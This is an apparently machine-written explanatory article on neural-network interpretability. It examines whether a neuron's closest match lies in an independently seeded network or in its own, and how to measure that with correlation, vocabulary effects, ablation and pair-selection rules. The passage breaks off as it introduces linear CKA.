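# Whether neurons are more alike across independently trained networks than within one network, and how to test it

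## Neurons, training runs and the two kinds of pair

An artificial neural network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons, each of which outputs a number when the network receives an input. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the network predicts well. Two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different networks, even if the design and the data are the same. The neuron most similar to a given neuron could then be in its own network or in the other one. One hypothesis is that it is more often in the other network.

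Some neurons in language models respond to letters of the alphabet. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT2-medium, a small language model by present standards, each trained from a different random starting state. It found neurons that fire most strongly on one letter standing alone and more weakly on text that begins with that letter. For 18 of the 26 letters, such a neuron had a clear match in the other copies. For some letters, the same network also contained several near-duplicates. A letter neuron can therefore resemble both a neuron in its own network and one in another network, and the hypothesis is about which of the two is more similar to it. Two different neurons in the same trained network are called a within-model pair, and two neurons from independently trained networks are called a cross-model pair.

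### What a neuron computes

Language models of this type, called transformers, read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, a vector $x$, which successive layers read and add to. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token separately, and the neurons are in these. In the GPT-2 models an MLP layer computes

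$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are tables of weights, $b_{\text{in}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ are constants fixed in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. Neuron $j$ multiplies row $j$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ with $x$ entry by entry, sums the products, adds its constant and applies $\sigma$ to get its activation. It then adds column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by the activation, to the running vector. This is its only effect on the rest of the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) likewise describes an MLP neuron as a fixed vector that the context switches on. GPT2-medium has 98,304 such neurons. In a convolutional network, the classic design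 for images, the equivalent unit is a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the picture.

Many newer language models use a gated version. Each neuron forms two weighted sums of $x$ instead of one, passes the first through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the second. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so a neuron can either add or subtract its vector. Recent work often describes these two signs, or "poles", separately. Anyone comparing neurons in these models has to decide whether a match at one pole is enough.

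### What changes when only the seed changes

The seed is the number that starts the random number generator for a training run. It fixes the initial weights and often the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) isolated its effect with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, keeping everything but the seeds constant. Accuracy on standard tests hardly depended on the seed, apart from two runs of the largest model in which the error jumped suddenly during training. But agreement on individual answers between models that differed only in seed settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

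So networks trained from different seeds perform equally well but compute slightly different functions. This difference may shrink as models get larger. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how far apart such models' predictions were, token by token. They found that the predictions of larger models became more similar again late in training, while those of the smallest models never did. Gurnee and colleagues varied only the seed because they considered it the smallest possible change. If so, the similarity between models that differ only in seed should be a rough upper limit for models that also differ in data or design.

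### Why counterparts have to be searched for

Neurons have index numbers, but the numbers mean nothing. Suppose someone exchanges neurons 17 and 40 of a layer by swapping their rows in $W_{\text{in}}$, their entries in $b_{\text{in}}$ and their columns in $W_{\text{out}}$. The layer's output is a sum over neurons, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the network computes exactly what it did before. The same holds for any reordering. If the matrix $P$ shuffles the neurons, then

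$$W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) = (W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}x + Pb_{\text{in}})$$

because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately and $P^{\top}$ undoes the shuffle. This is permutation symmetry. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of equivalent orderings at about $10^{3498}$ for a modest network of three layers with 512 neurons each, against some $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe. Only the seed decides which of these orderings a training run ends in. Neuron 17 of one network thus has no reason to correspond to neuron 17 of another, and a researcher who wants its counterpart has to compare it with every candidate.

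A second symmetry comes from duplicating neurons. If a neuron adds a vector $v$ to the output, replacing it with two identical neurons that each add $v/2$ leaves the network's output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out this and related cases for networks with one hidden layer, and shows that the freedom to make such changes grows as a network gets more neurons than its function requires. Two networks could therefore give the same answer to every input even if one of them consisted largely of duplicates, so finding out which arrangement training produces requires measuring the neurons themselves.

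### Measuring how alike two neurons are

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation of activations. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks, or through the one network for a within-model pair, and writes down the two neurons' activations $a_i$ and $b_i$ on each input $i$. With $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

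The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and it reaches 1 when one neuron's activation is an increasing linear function of the other's. In an invented example with five tokens, neuron *u* of network A and neuron *v* of network B both respond to the letter b, while neuron *w*, also of network A, responds to any one-character token.

| Neuron | "b" | "bat" | "cat" | "the" | "7" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
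| *u* (network A) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *v* (network B) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| *w* (network A) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The deviations of *u* from its average are 3, 1, −1, −1 and −2; those of *v* are 6, 4, −2, −4 and −4. Multiplying them token by token and adding the products gives 36. The squared deviations sum to 16 for *u* and 88 for *v*, so $r = 36/\sqrt{16 \times 88} \approx 0.96$. The same steps for *u* and *w* give $5/\sqrt{16 \times 30} \approx 0.23$. If these three were the only neurons, the nearest neighbour of *u* would be in the other network, as the hypothesis predicts.

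*v* fires about twice as hard as *u*, but this does not affect the correlation. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) chose correlation for this reason in *Convergent Learning*, an early comparison of separately trained image networks, and defined it both for neurons in the same network and for neurons in different ones. Ignoring scale is sensible because halving a neuron's activation and doubling its outgoing weights often leaves the network's output unchanged. In practice, the calculation uses far more than five inputs. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens. Even then, correlation captures only when a neuron fires and not how it affects later computation, which is also part of its functional role.

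### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this token begins with b" or "this passage is about medicine". Some neurons, like the letter neurons, seem to respond to one feature each, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gave two examples that became standard: a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own mixture of neurons. Researchers can observe that a neuron is polysemantic, but superposition is a hypothesis about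 the cause, and the same paper showed that polysemantic neurons can occur without it. Its example is a network with a single on/off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. The network's average error is lower if the neuron fires for two features (about 0.7) than if it fires for only one (about 0.8).

### Two opposing expectations

One argument is that a neuron should have its closest match in another network rather than in its own. A network has a limited number of neurons, and a second neuron with the same function as the first adds little, so training should spread the neurons over different functions. A separately trained network learns from the same data and needs much the same functions. Each neuron would then differ from the others in its own network and have a counterpart in the other network, much as a football team's goalkeeper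 has more in common with the opposing goalkeeper than with any teammate.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched neurons across language models of up to 30 billion parameters and gave this reasoning a mathematical form in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. In their model, features compete for neurons, and the most useful features each come to dominate one neuron. Those neurons recur across networks because the same feature drives them in each one. The remaining features end up in mixtures that differ between networks, which makes the neurons that carry them hard to match. For the dominant features, the model yields exactly the pattern that the hypothesis describes, with one dedicated neuron in each network. But Dravid and colleagues did not measure whether these neurons have duplicates within a network. The absence of duplicates follows from the threshold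 they set for counting a feature as matched. The model also gives the hypothesis much less support for neurons that carry mixtures.

There are two separate reasons to expect the opposite. The first is that networks may repeat themselves, as the near-duplicate letter neurons suggest. Gurnee and colleagues mention several possible reasons for this, including that training penalises large weights, which favours spreading a job over several neurons, and that a group of slightly noisy copies makes smaller errors on average than a single neuron. If networks do repeat themselves, a neuron's closest match would often be a duplicate in the same network.

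The other reason is that each network may have its own idiosyncrasies. In the example of the on/off neuron, firing for the first and second features is exactly as good as firing for the first and third, so two runs could settle on different groupings. The neurons in a layer also read vectors built by the same earlier layers. A quirk in those vectors affects many neurons in that network and none in other networks, and it can make two neurons correlate even when neither duplicates the other. On this account, a neuron's nearest neighbour can be in its own network even if that network has no duplicates, as long as other networks have no good match for it.

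One expectation could hold for some neurons in a network and the other for others. That is why the hypothesis is worded as "more often", and why a few striking examples cannot settle it.

### What depends on the answer

Explaining what a neuron does takes work, and new models appear every few months. Gurnee and colleagues recall a hope from earlier research on image networks that researchers could have a kind of periodic table of network components to consult when they open an unfamiliar model. An entry for a neuron is useful there only if the new model contains a neuron with the same role. By Gurnee and colleagues' criterion, only 1 to 5 percent of neurons recurred across seeds. These may matter out of proportion to their number, since Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* that switching such neurons off disturbed a model's predictions more than switching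 off the others. If a neuron's closest match is usually in its own network, an explanation of it helps mostly with similar neurons in the same model, and it would make sense to group those before explaining any of them. The closest match can still be a poor one, however. A neuron whose best correlation is 0.3 in another network and 0.2 in its own counts in favour of the hypothesis, but the match is too weak to use for looking up what the neuron does.

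The answer also bears on whether the single neuron is a sensible thing to study. Bricken and colleagues thought it was not and turned to sparse autoencoders, and much of the field followed. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2026 opinion began to shift back. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a description of a model's computation can be as sparse when it uses neurons as when it uses autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but acknowledged that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then wrote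 short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish random text from passages that make a neuron fire with 95 percent accuracy.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what it adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. One of their neurons promotes the word "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, it would look like a textbook polysemantic neuron.

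inneratom-ai (2026) disagrees in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tested 23 open models and found that larger ones use a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model uses about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction in a larger model therefore involves more neurons, however clear each one is. Comparing training runs adds a different kind of evidence to this dispute, because a neuron can be perfectly clear and still exist only because of one run's random seed.

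## What makes two neurons' roles the same

"The same role" can mean that two neurons respond to the same inputs, that they have the same effect on later layers or on the output, or that switching either one off changes the network's behaviour in the same way. Each meaning has its own measures, which can give different results for the same pair. For example, two neurons with highly correlated activations can still affect the rest of the network differently.

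### Responding to the same inputs

Pearson correlation captures a straight-line relation between two activations. Mutual information captures any statistical relation. To compute it, a researcher sorts each neuron's activations into ranges, or bins, and counts how often each combination of bins occurs:

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of tokens on which one neuron's activation is in bin $a$ while the other's is in bin $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each neuron alone. The mutual information is zero if the two activations are independent. Suppose one neuron outputs −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and another outputs 1 whenever the first is at −1 or 1, and 0 otherwise. Their correlation is 0, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the maximum possible for the second neuron. Correlation can miss this kind of relationship in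 gated neurons, which can be active at both positive and negative values.

However, mutual information has no sign, so a neuron that fires on certain tokens and a neuron that fires on all the others score as high as two neurons that fire on the same tokens. Mutual information also takes more data to estimate than correlation, because every combination of bins needs enough tokens. Gurnee and colleagues used it to find neurons whose activation depends on the position in the text, but they used correlation to compare neurons with one another.

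*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposed a simpler comparison based on the set of inputs that make each neuron fire. The similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on which both neurons fire divided by the number on which at least one does. In the earlier five-token example, *u* fires on four tokens and *v* on three of those four, which gives 0.75, while *u* and *w* share one token out of five, which gives 0.2. Correlation ranks the two pairs in the same order, but the Jaccard index leaves out how strongly the neurons fire. It suits networks whose inactive neurons output exactly zero. In the GPT-2 models, inactive neurons output small negative numbers, so a researcher has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as firing.

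### Having the same effect on the output

At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the running vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the same matrix by a neuron's output vector gives the neuron's vocabulary effect:

$$e_j = W_U\,w_{\text{out}}^{(j)}$$

We can describe a neuron's role by a list with one number per vocabulary token. Each number is how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score per unit of activation, ignoring what later layers do with the neuron's output. The similarity of two neurons is then the correlation between their lists.

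With this method, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT2-medium that raise the scores of years between 1700 and 2050, neurons that lower the scores of tokens containing an open parenthesis, and neurons that raise the scores of all tokens beginning with a space and lower the rest. Neurons that promote a set of tokens became more common from about the middle of the network, but neurons that suppress a set outnumbered them at the very end. All five seeds had this pattern, although this does not establish that each neuron has a counterpart in the other networks.

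The vocabulary effect covers only the direct path to the output, but a neuron in an early layer acts largely through the layers after it. The J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), accounts for those layers. *J-space, open models*, an informal and largely AI-written follow-up by Elie, describes the procedure as changing the running vector at layer $\ell$ slightly, recording how the final layer changes, and averaging over many positions and prompts. The averages form a matrix $J_\ell$, and the neuron's effect becomes $W_U J_\ell\, w_{\text{out}}^{(j)}$. An average can hide effects that differ between contexts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it is reasonable to compare neurons at different depths.

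Some neurons affect the output without favouring any particular token. Neuron 945 in layer 23 of GPT2-medium has unusually large weights, yet its vocabulary effect varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at increasingly high values. As the running vector grew, the model's last normalisation step divided it by a larger number, which shrank all differences between scores. The model became less certain, but the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. Comparing two such "entropy neurons" by their vocabulary effects would therefore mostly compare noise.

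### Causing the same change when switched off

To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with a constant $c$, usually zero or the neuron's average, and run the network again. If $L_t$ is the loss at token $t$, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, the effect of ablating neuron $j$ is

$$\Delta L_j(t) = L_t(a_j \leftarrow c) - L_t$$

The average change in loss over all tokens when a neuron is ablated measures how important the neuron is. Two equally important neurons may have nothing else in common, so a test of similarity has to correlate their changes token by token. Using the changes in all the logits instead of the loss gives a finer comparison. Ablation works for entropy neurons, and researchers can also restrict it to one path. Gurnee and colleagues removed a layer-4 neuron's contribution from the input of a single attention head in the next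 layer. The head then attended less to the start of the text, where heads attend when they are effectively off, and its output grew, which showed that the neuron had been suppressing the head's output.

Measuring these effects by ablation takes one extra run of the model per neuron, or 98,304 runs over the same text for GPT2-medium. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at the original activation by the change in activation, and its estimates correlated with the measured effects at only 0.05. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the ablated to the original activation, and its estimates correlated at 0.98. The test used eight short passages and treated each of the model's six layers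 as a whole, so the figures for single neurons could differ.

Ablation effects depend on the rest of the network, too. If two duplicate neurons share a task, removing one does less damage than removing a single neuron that does the whole task. McCann also trained small transformers to track nested brackets and used the effects of ablating components in one seed to predict the effects in others. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.52 to 0.69, far below the 0.99 McCann had set in advance as the standard for a match, even though the networks had learned the same task. A weak match under ablation can therefore come from differences in the rest of the network as well as from differences between the neurons themselves.

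### Comparing written descriptions

Another option is to have a language model describe each neuron and to compare the descriptions. If $E(d)$ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of description $d$, the similarity is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{E(d_i)\cdot E(d_j)}{\lVert E(d_i)\rVert\,\lVert E(d_j)\rVert}$$

Comparing descriptions of neurons works for any two models, whatever their design, but it is the weakest of the measures because it doesn't compare the neurons themselves. The descriptions have improved. Tigges and colleagues used them to simulate strong activations token by token and recovered 73 percent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. But they tested how well descriptions predict when a neuron fires only against random text. A description such as "medical text" could pass that test for many different medical neurons, and a nearest-neighbour search has to tell such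 neurons apart.

Whether a neuron seems to have one role or several also depends on how it is described. Cammarata discusses a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated roles. In many of these cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come, which the describing tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

### Which measures work across models

A cross-model comparison needs quantities that mean the same thing in both networks. Raw weight vectors do not meet this condition. Suppose $R$ is a rotation, and someone rotates the running vector everywhere in a network, so that $x$ becomes $Rx$. To compensate, $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $W_{\text{in}}R^{\top}$, each output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ becomes $Rw_{\text{out}}$, and $W_U$ becomes $W_U R^{\top}$, with similar changes in the attention layers. In models whose normalisation only divides by the vector's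 length, the network still computes the same function, because

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top})(Rx)=W_{\text{in}}x \qquad\text{and}\qquad (W_U R^{\top})(Rw_{\text{out}})=W_U w_{\text{out}}$$

The rotation leaves every activation and every vocabulary effect the same, but it changes the direction of the raw output vector. With 512 dimensions and a random rotation, the typical cosine between a neuron's old and new output vectors is only about 0.04 in magnitude, even though it is the same neuron. This problem does not arise within one model, so a weight comparison could find near-duplicates there and miss equally good matches in another model. Using it to compare within-model pairs with cross-model pairs would therefore give the wrong answer.

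| Measure | Within one model | Across seeds | Across different tokenisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, mutual information or overlap of activations | Yes | Yes | After matching stretches of text |
| Cosine of raw weight vectors | Yes | No | No |
| Vocabulary effect | Yes | Yes | On shared tokens only |
| Ablation effect | Yes | Yes, but it depends on the surrounding network | After matching stretches of text |
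| Written description | Yes | Yes | Yes |

McCann measured how far the internal coordinates of separately trained models differ. The experiment used the bracket-tracking networks and nine seeds of Pythia-70m. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the running vectors of one seed and then applied it to another. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. Across seeds of Pythia-70m it averaged between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the place in the network, and it was negative from the second layer onward. McCann then fitted the one rotation that brings the two seeds' vectors closest together:

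$$R^{*}=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert X_B R - X_A\rVert_F$$

where each row of $X_A$ and $X_B$ is a running vector for the same token in the two models, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. After this rotation the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. Most of the mismatch thus came from the choice of coordinates.

McCann argues that the rotations are completely random. Their average distance from no rotation was 31.99, against 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and their eigenvalues also had the expected distribution. These two tests alone are weak evidence, since a matrix that only reorders the coordinates in one long cycle would pass both. McCann checked for reorderings separately and found that the nearest one was 29.6 away, about as far as for a random matrix. It is harder to explain why the autoencoders' output directions matched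 across seeds with an average cosine above 0.9, when the best match between randomly rotated directions should be around 0.2. The high cosines need some explanation other than shared coordinates.

The practical point about raw weights holds as long as the rotations are large, even if they aren't perfectly random. We don't know how large they are in big models. In the summary *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann notes that the experiment included no model near 10 billion parameters and invites others to try it at that size. The finding is also about the running vector, not the neurons. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's activations would generally change what the network computes. Two networks could have running vectors that are heavily rotated relative to each other and still contain the same neurons.

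### Whether the measures agree

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether neurons that are similar in their inputs are also similar in their effects. They trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached 80 percent accuracy. For every pair of neurons in a layer they computed two "upstream" measures, based on what drives the neurons, and two "downstream" measures, based on what the neurons do:

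- covariance: how much the two activations vary together across images
- input sensitivity: whether the same small changes to the image move both neurons
- output sensitivity: whether small changes to the two neurons move the ten output scores in the same way
- loss Hessian: how much the effect of one neuron on the loss depends on the other neuron's activation

With $h_i$ for the activation of neuron $i$, $y$ for the output scores and $K$ images, covariance and output sensitivity are

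$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k}(h_{ik}-\bar h_i)(h_{jk}-\bar h_j)\right|\qquad S^{\text{out}}_{ij}=\frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_i}\cdot\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

They used each measure with and without normalisation, which gave eight versions. The normalised covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. For each version, an algorithm then divided the layer into clusters of similar neurons.

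Lange and colleagues found that the upstream measures usually produced similar clusters of neurons, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream clusters agreed little with the downstream ones. They had expected all the measures to give consistent results. The disagreement between upstream and downstream clusters was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. A difference in sign cannot explain it, because all the measures use absolute values and so treat neurons with opposite effects as similar.

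These networks were tiny, with only ten outputs, and the algorithm rarely found more than six clusters per layer. Two measures could produce different clusters this broad and still give the same nearest neighbour for a neuron with a near-exact duplicate. The study also compared neurons only within a network. It does show that similar inputs are poor evidence of similar effects, at least for ordinary pairs. How poor may depend on how a network was trained, because dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made groups of neurons behave almost like copies of each other.

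### Hard cases

GPT2-medium has many neurons that promote years and many that suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. They think these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the two kinds of neurons together produce a well-calibrated prediction. If so, a promoting and a suppressing neuron could have highly correlated activations while pushing the prediction in opposite directions.

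Combining the two measures solves this problem. At each token $t$, neuron $i$ directly adds $a_i(t)\,e_i(k)$ to the score of vocabulary token $k$. If $C_i$ is the table of these contributions over all $t$ and $k$, then

$$\cos(C_i,C_j)=\cos(a_i,a_j)\times\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The result is close to 1 only if the neurons' activations and effects both match, and it is negative for a promoter and a suppressor that fire together. The product is also useful for gated neurons, where the sign of an activation is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both the ungated input weights and the output vector negates every activation but leaves the network's output unchanged. Two seeds could therefore contain the same neuron with a correlation of −1, a match that the product would find but a search for the highest correlation would miss.

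Two neurons can be highly correlated even if they agree only on common inputs. Suppose both fire at full strength on a feature that occurs in one token out of 100, and each also fires on a rare feature of its own, in one token out of 10,000. Their correlation is about 0.99, although they have nothing in common on the rare inputs. Mutual information, overlap and average ablation loss have the same weakness, because common tokens dominate all of them. Gurnee and colleagues offered this as one possible explanation for the near-duplicates in their models, but did not test the rare inputs directly. Few of the pairs had nearly identical weights, which is consistent with this explanation but also with groups of noisy copies. Testing the explanation requires enough text in which the rare features occur.

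**A neuron's two poles can have different roles.** In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a gated model, Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence at two extremes, or poles: above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the model's expert layers raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. If two neurons have the same positive pole, active on 1 percent of tokens, and unrelated negative poles that are just as frequent and strong, their overall correlation is 0.5. This suggests a moderate resemblance, although they share one role completely and the other not at all. Computing the correlation for each pole separately reveals the difference. Because the signs are arbitrary, the positive pole of one neuron must also be compared with the negative pole of the other.

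**One output for unrelated inputs.** Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap report that an automated description of what activates it does not mention John. Someone comparing descriptions would therefore not match it with a neuron in another model that promotes the same name. Comparing activations could also miss the match, because the correlation could be low if the other neuron responded to different Johns. Comparing vocabulary effects would reveal the match, but only if the researcher tracks the sign. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Anyone who read the vector without reversing it would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

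### What activation correlation can support

A high correlation is evidence that two neurons fire on the same inputs, but only for the kind of text the researcher used and mainly for features common in that text. Correlation has the same scale for pairs within a network and pairs across networks, so it can test whether neurons respond to inputs more similarly across networks than within one. It cannot establish that two neurons have the same functional role. A low correlation also does not prove that a neuron has no counterpart, because the counterpart may have the opposite sign or produce the same output in other contexts.

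These errors may not affect within-network and cross-network pairs equally. If promoting and suppressing neurons often fire together within a network, correlation will overstate how similar their roles are. A test based on correlation alone would then count them as close matches, and could reject the hypothesis even if each neuron's true counterpart were in the other network.

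## Three readings of the hypothesis

After choosing a similarity measure such as correlation, a researcher still has to decide which pairs of neurons to compare. If two networks differ only in their random seed, a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million within-model pairs in each network and about 16.8 million cross-model pairs between them. "Cross-model pairs are more similar" could refer to the average over all these pairs, to pairs chosen by a matching procedure, or to each neuron paired with its most similar neuron. One of these claims can be true and another false for the same two networks.

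### Rules for selecting pairs

| Rule | Cross-model pairs it selects | Can a neuron appear in several pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Every neuron of A with every neuron of B | Yes |
| One-to-one matching | The pairing of A's neurons with B's that has the highest total similarity | No |
| Nearest neighbour | Each neuron of A with the most similar neuron of B | Only neurons of B |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Pairs in which each neuron is the other's nearest neighbour | No |

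Each rule also has a within-model version, which replaces network B with A and doesn't allow a neuron to be paired with itself. Li and colleagues used both the one-to-one rule and the nearest-neighbour rule, which they called semi-matching. They noted that the nearest-neighbour total is never lower than the one-to-one total, because each neuron is paired with its most similar partner even if another neuron has the same partner.

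The mutual rule defines Rosetta neurons. A neuron $u$ of A and a neuron $v$ of B form a Rosetta pair if

$$v=\arg\max_{v'\in B} r(u,v')\qquad\text{and}\qquad u=\arg\max_{u'\in A} r(u',v)$$

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which introduced the term for image networks, required only that each neuron be among the other's five nearest neighbors. It also applied this rule to a single image generator to group "synonym" neurons, which express the same concept. Dravid and colleagues reduced the number from five to one in their 2026 study.

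Two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours without being similar. Suppose the $n \times n$ cross-model similarities were independent random numbers. A pair would be mutual if its similarity were the largest of the $2n-1$ numbers in its row and column, which would happen with probability $1/(2n-1)$. The expected number of mutual pairs would be $n^2/(2n-1)$, so about half of all neurons would have a partner by chance. Dravid and colleagues found few mutual pairs between untrained networks, so similarities between real neurons do not behave like independent random numbers. One possible reason is that a few neurons are the nearest neighbour of many others.

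The mutual rule also cannot test the hypothesis alone, since it ignores the neuron's own network, which may contain an even closer duplicate.

### The average over all pairs

The simplest reading is that the mean correlation is higher over all cross-model pairs of neurons than over all within-model pairs. This can almost never be true by more than a trivial amount, whatever the networks have learned.

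To see why, write each neuron's activations as a list with one number per token, subtract the average, and scale the list so that its squares add up to 1. Call these standardised lists $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for network A and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ for network B. The correlation of two neurons is then the dot product of their lists, and every neuron has a correlation of 1 with itself. Let $s_A$ be the sum of all the lists in A and $s_B$ the sum of those in B. A squared distance is never negative, so

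$$0\le\lVert s_A-s_B\rVert^2=\lVert s_A\rVert^2+\lVert s_B\rVert^2-2\,s_A\cdot s_B$$

Multiplying out $\lVert s_A\rVert^2$ gives the correlation of every neuron in A with every neuron in A. That is $n$ self-pairs, each equal to 1, and $n(n-1)$ other terms with an average of $w_A$. Network B gives the same with $w_B$. The last term contains all $n^2$ cross-model correlations, whose average is $c$. Therefore

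$$0\le 2n+n(n-1)(w_A+w_B)-2n^2c$$

With $w$ for the average of $w_A$ and $w_B$, dividing by $2n^2$ and rearranging gives

$$c-w\le\frac{1-w}{n}$$

For 4,096 neurons and a within-model mean of 0.02, the cross-model mean can be higher by at most $0.98/4096\approx 0.00024$. An exact copy of the network reaches this maximum. The difference is still small because only one cross-model pair in 4,096 consists of a neuron and its copy, and the other pairs are as similar as those within the network. The cross-model mean could be lower than the within-model mean by much more, about 0.04.

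The within-model mean has to include both networks. If A's neurons have a mean correlation of 0.01 and B's have 0.04, the cross-model mean can be as high as about 0.02. That is twice A's mean but below the average of the two networks, 0.025. Someone who measured within-model pairs only in network A could mistake this for support for the hypothesis.

The inequality is closely related to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it for any similarity function $k$ that is a dot product of some representation of the objects. Its square is

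$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. They show that this equals the squared distance between the two distributions' average representations, so it cannot be negative. With correlation as the similarity, the usual estimate from a sample is $w_A+w_B-2c$, or $2(w-c)$. The all-pairs reading is true exactly when this estimate is negative. Gretton and colleagues point out that it can be, but only because it leaves out the self-pairs. A slightly negative value is what one would expect now and then if the two networks' neurons came from the same distribution.

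Switching to another measure often does not help, because the argument works for any similarity that is a dot product of lists of length 1. Squared correlation is one, since

$$(a_i\cdot b_j)^2=\sum_{s,t}a_i(s)\,a_i(t)\;b_j(s)\,b_j(t)$$

For squared correlations, each neuron's vector is a table of products $a_i(s)\,a_i(t)$, one for each pair of tokens. This table also has length 1, so the same ceiling applies, with $w$ now the mean squared correlation within the networks. The ceiling also applies to the product of activation similarity and effect similarity, because that product is a cosine too.

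### Linear CKA is a ratio of two averages

Many published comparisons of trained networks use linear CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for the similarity of two whole layers. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. If $X$ and $Y$ are tables of the two layers' activations, with a row for each input, a column for each neuron and an average of zero in every column, then

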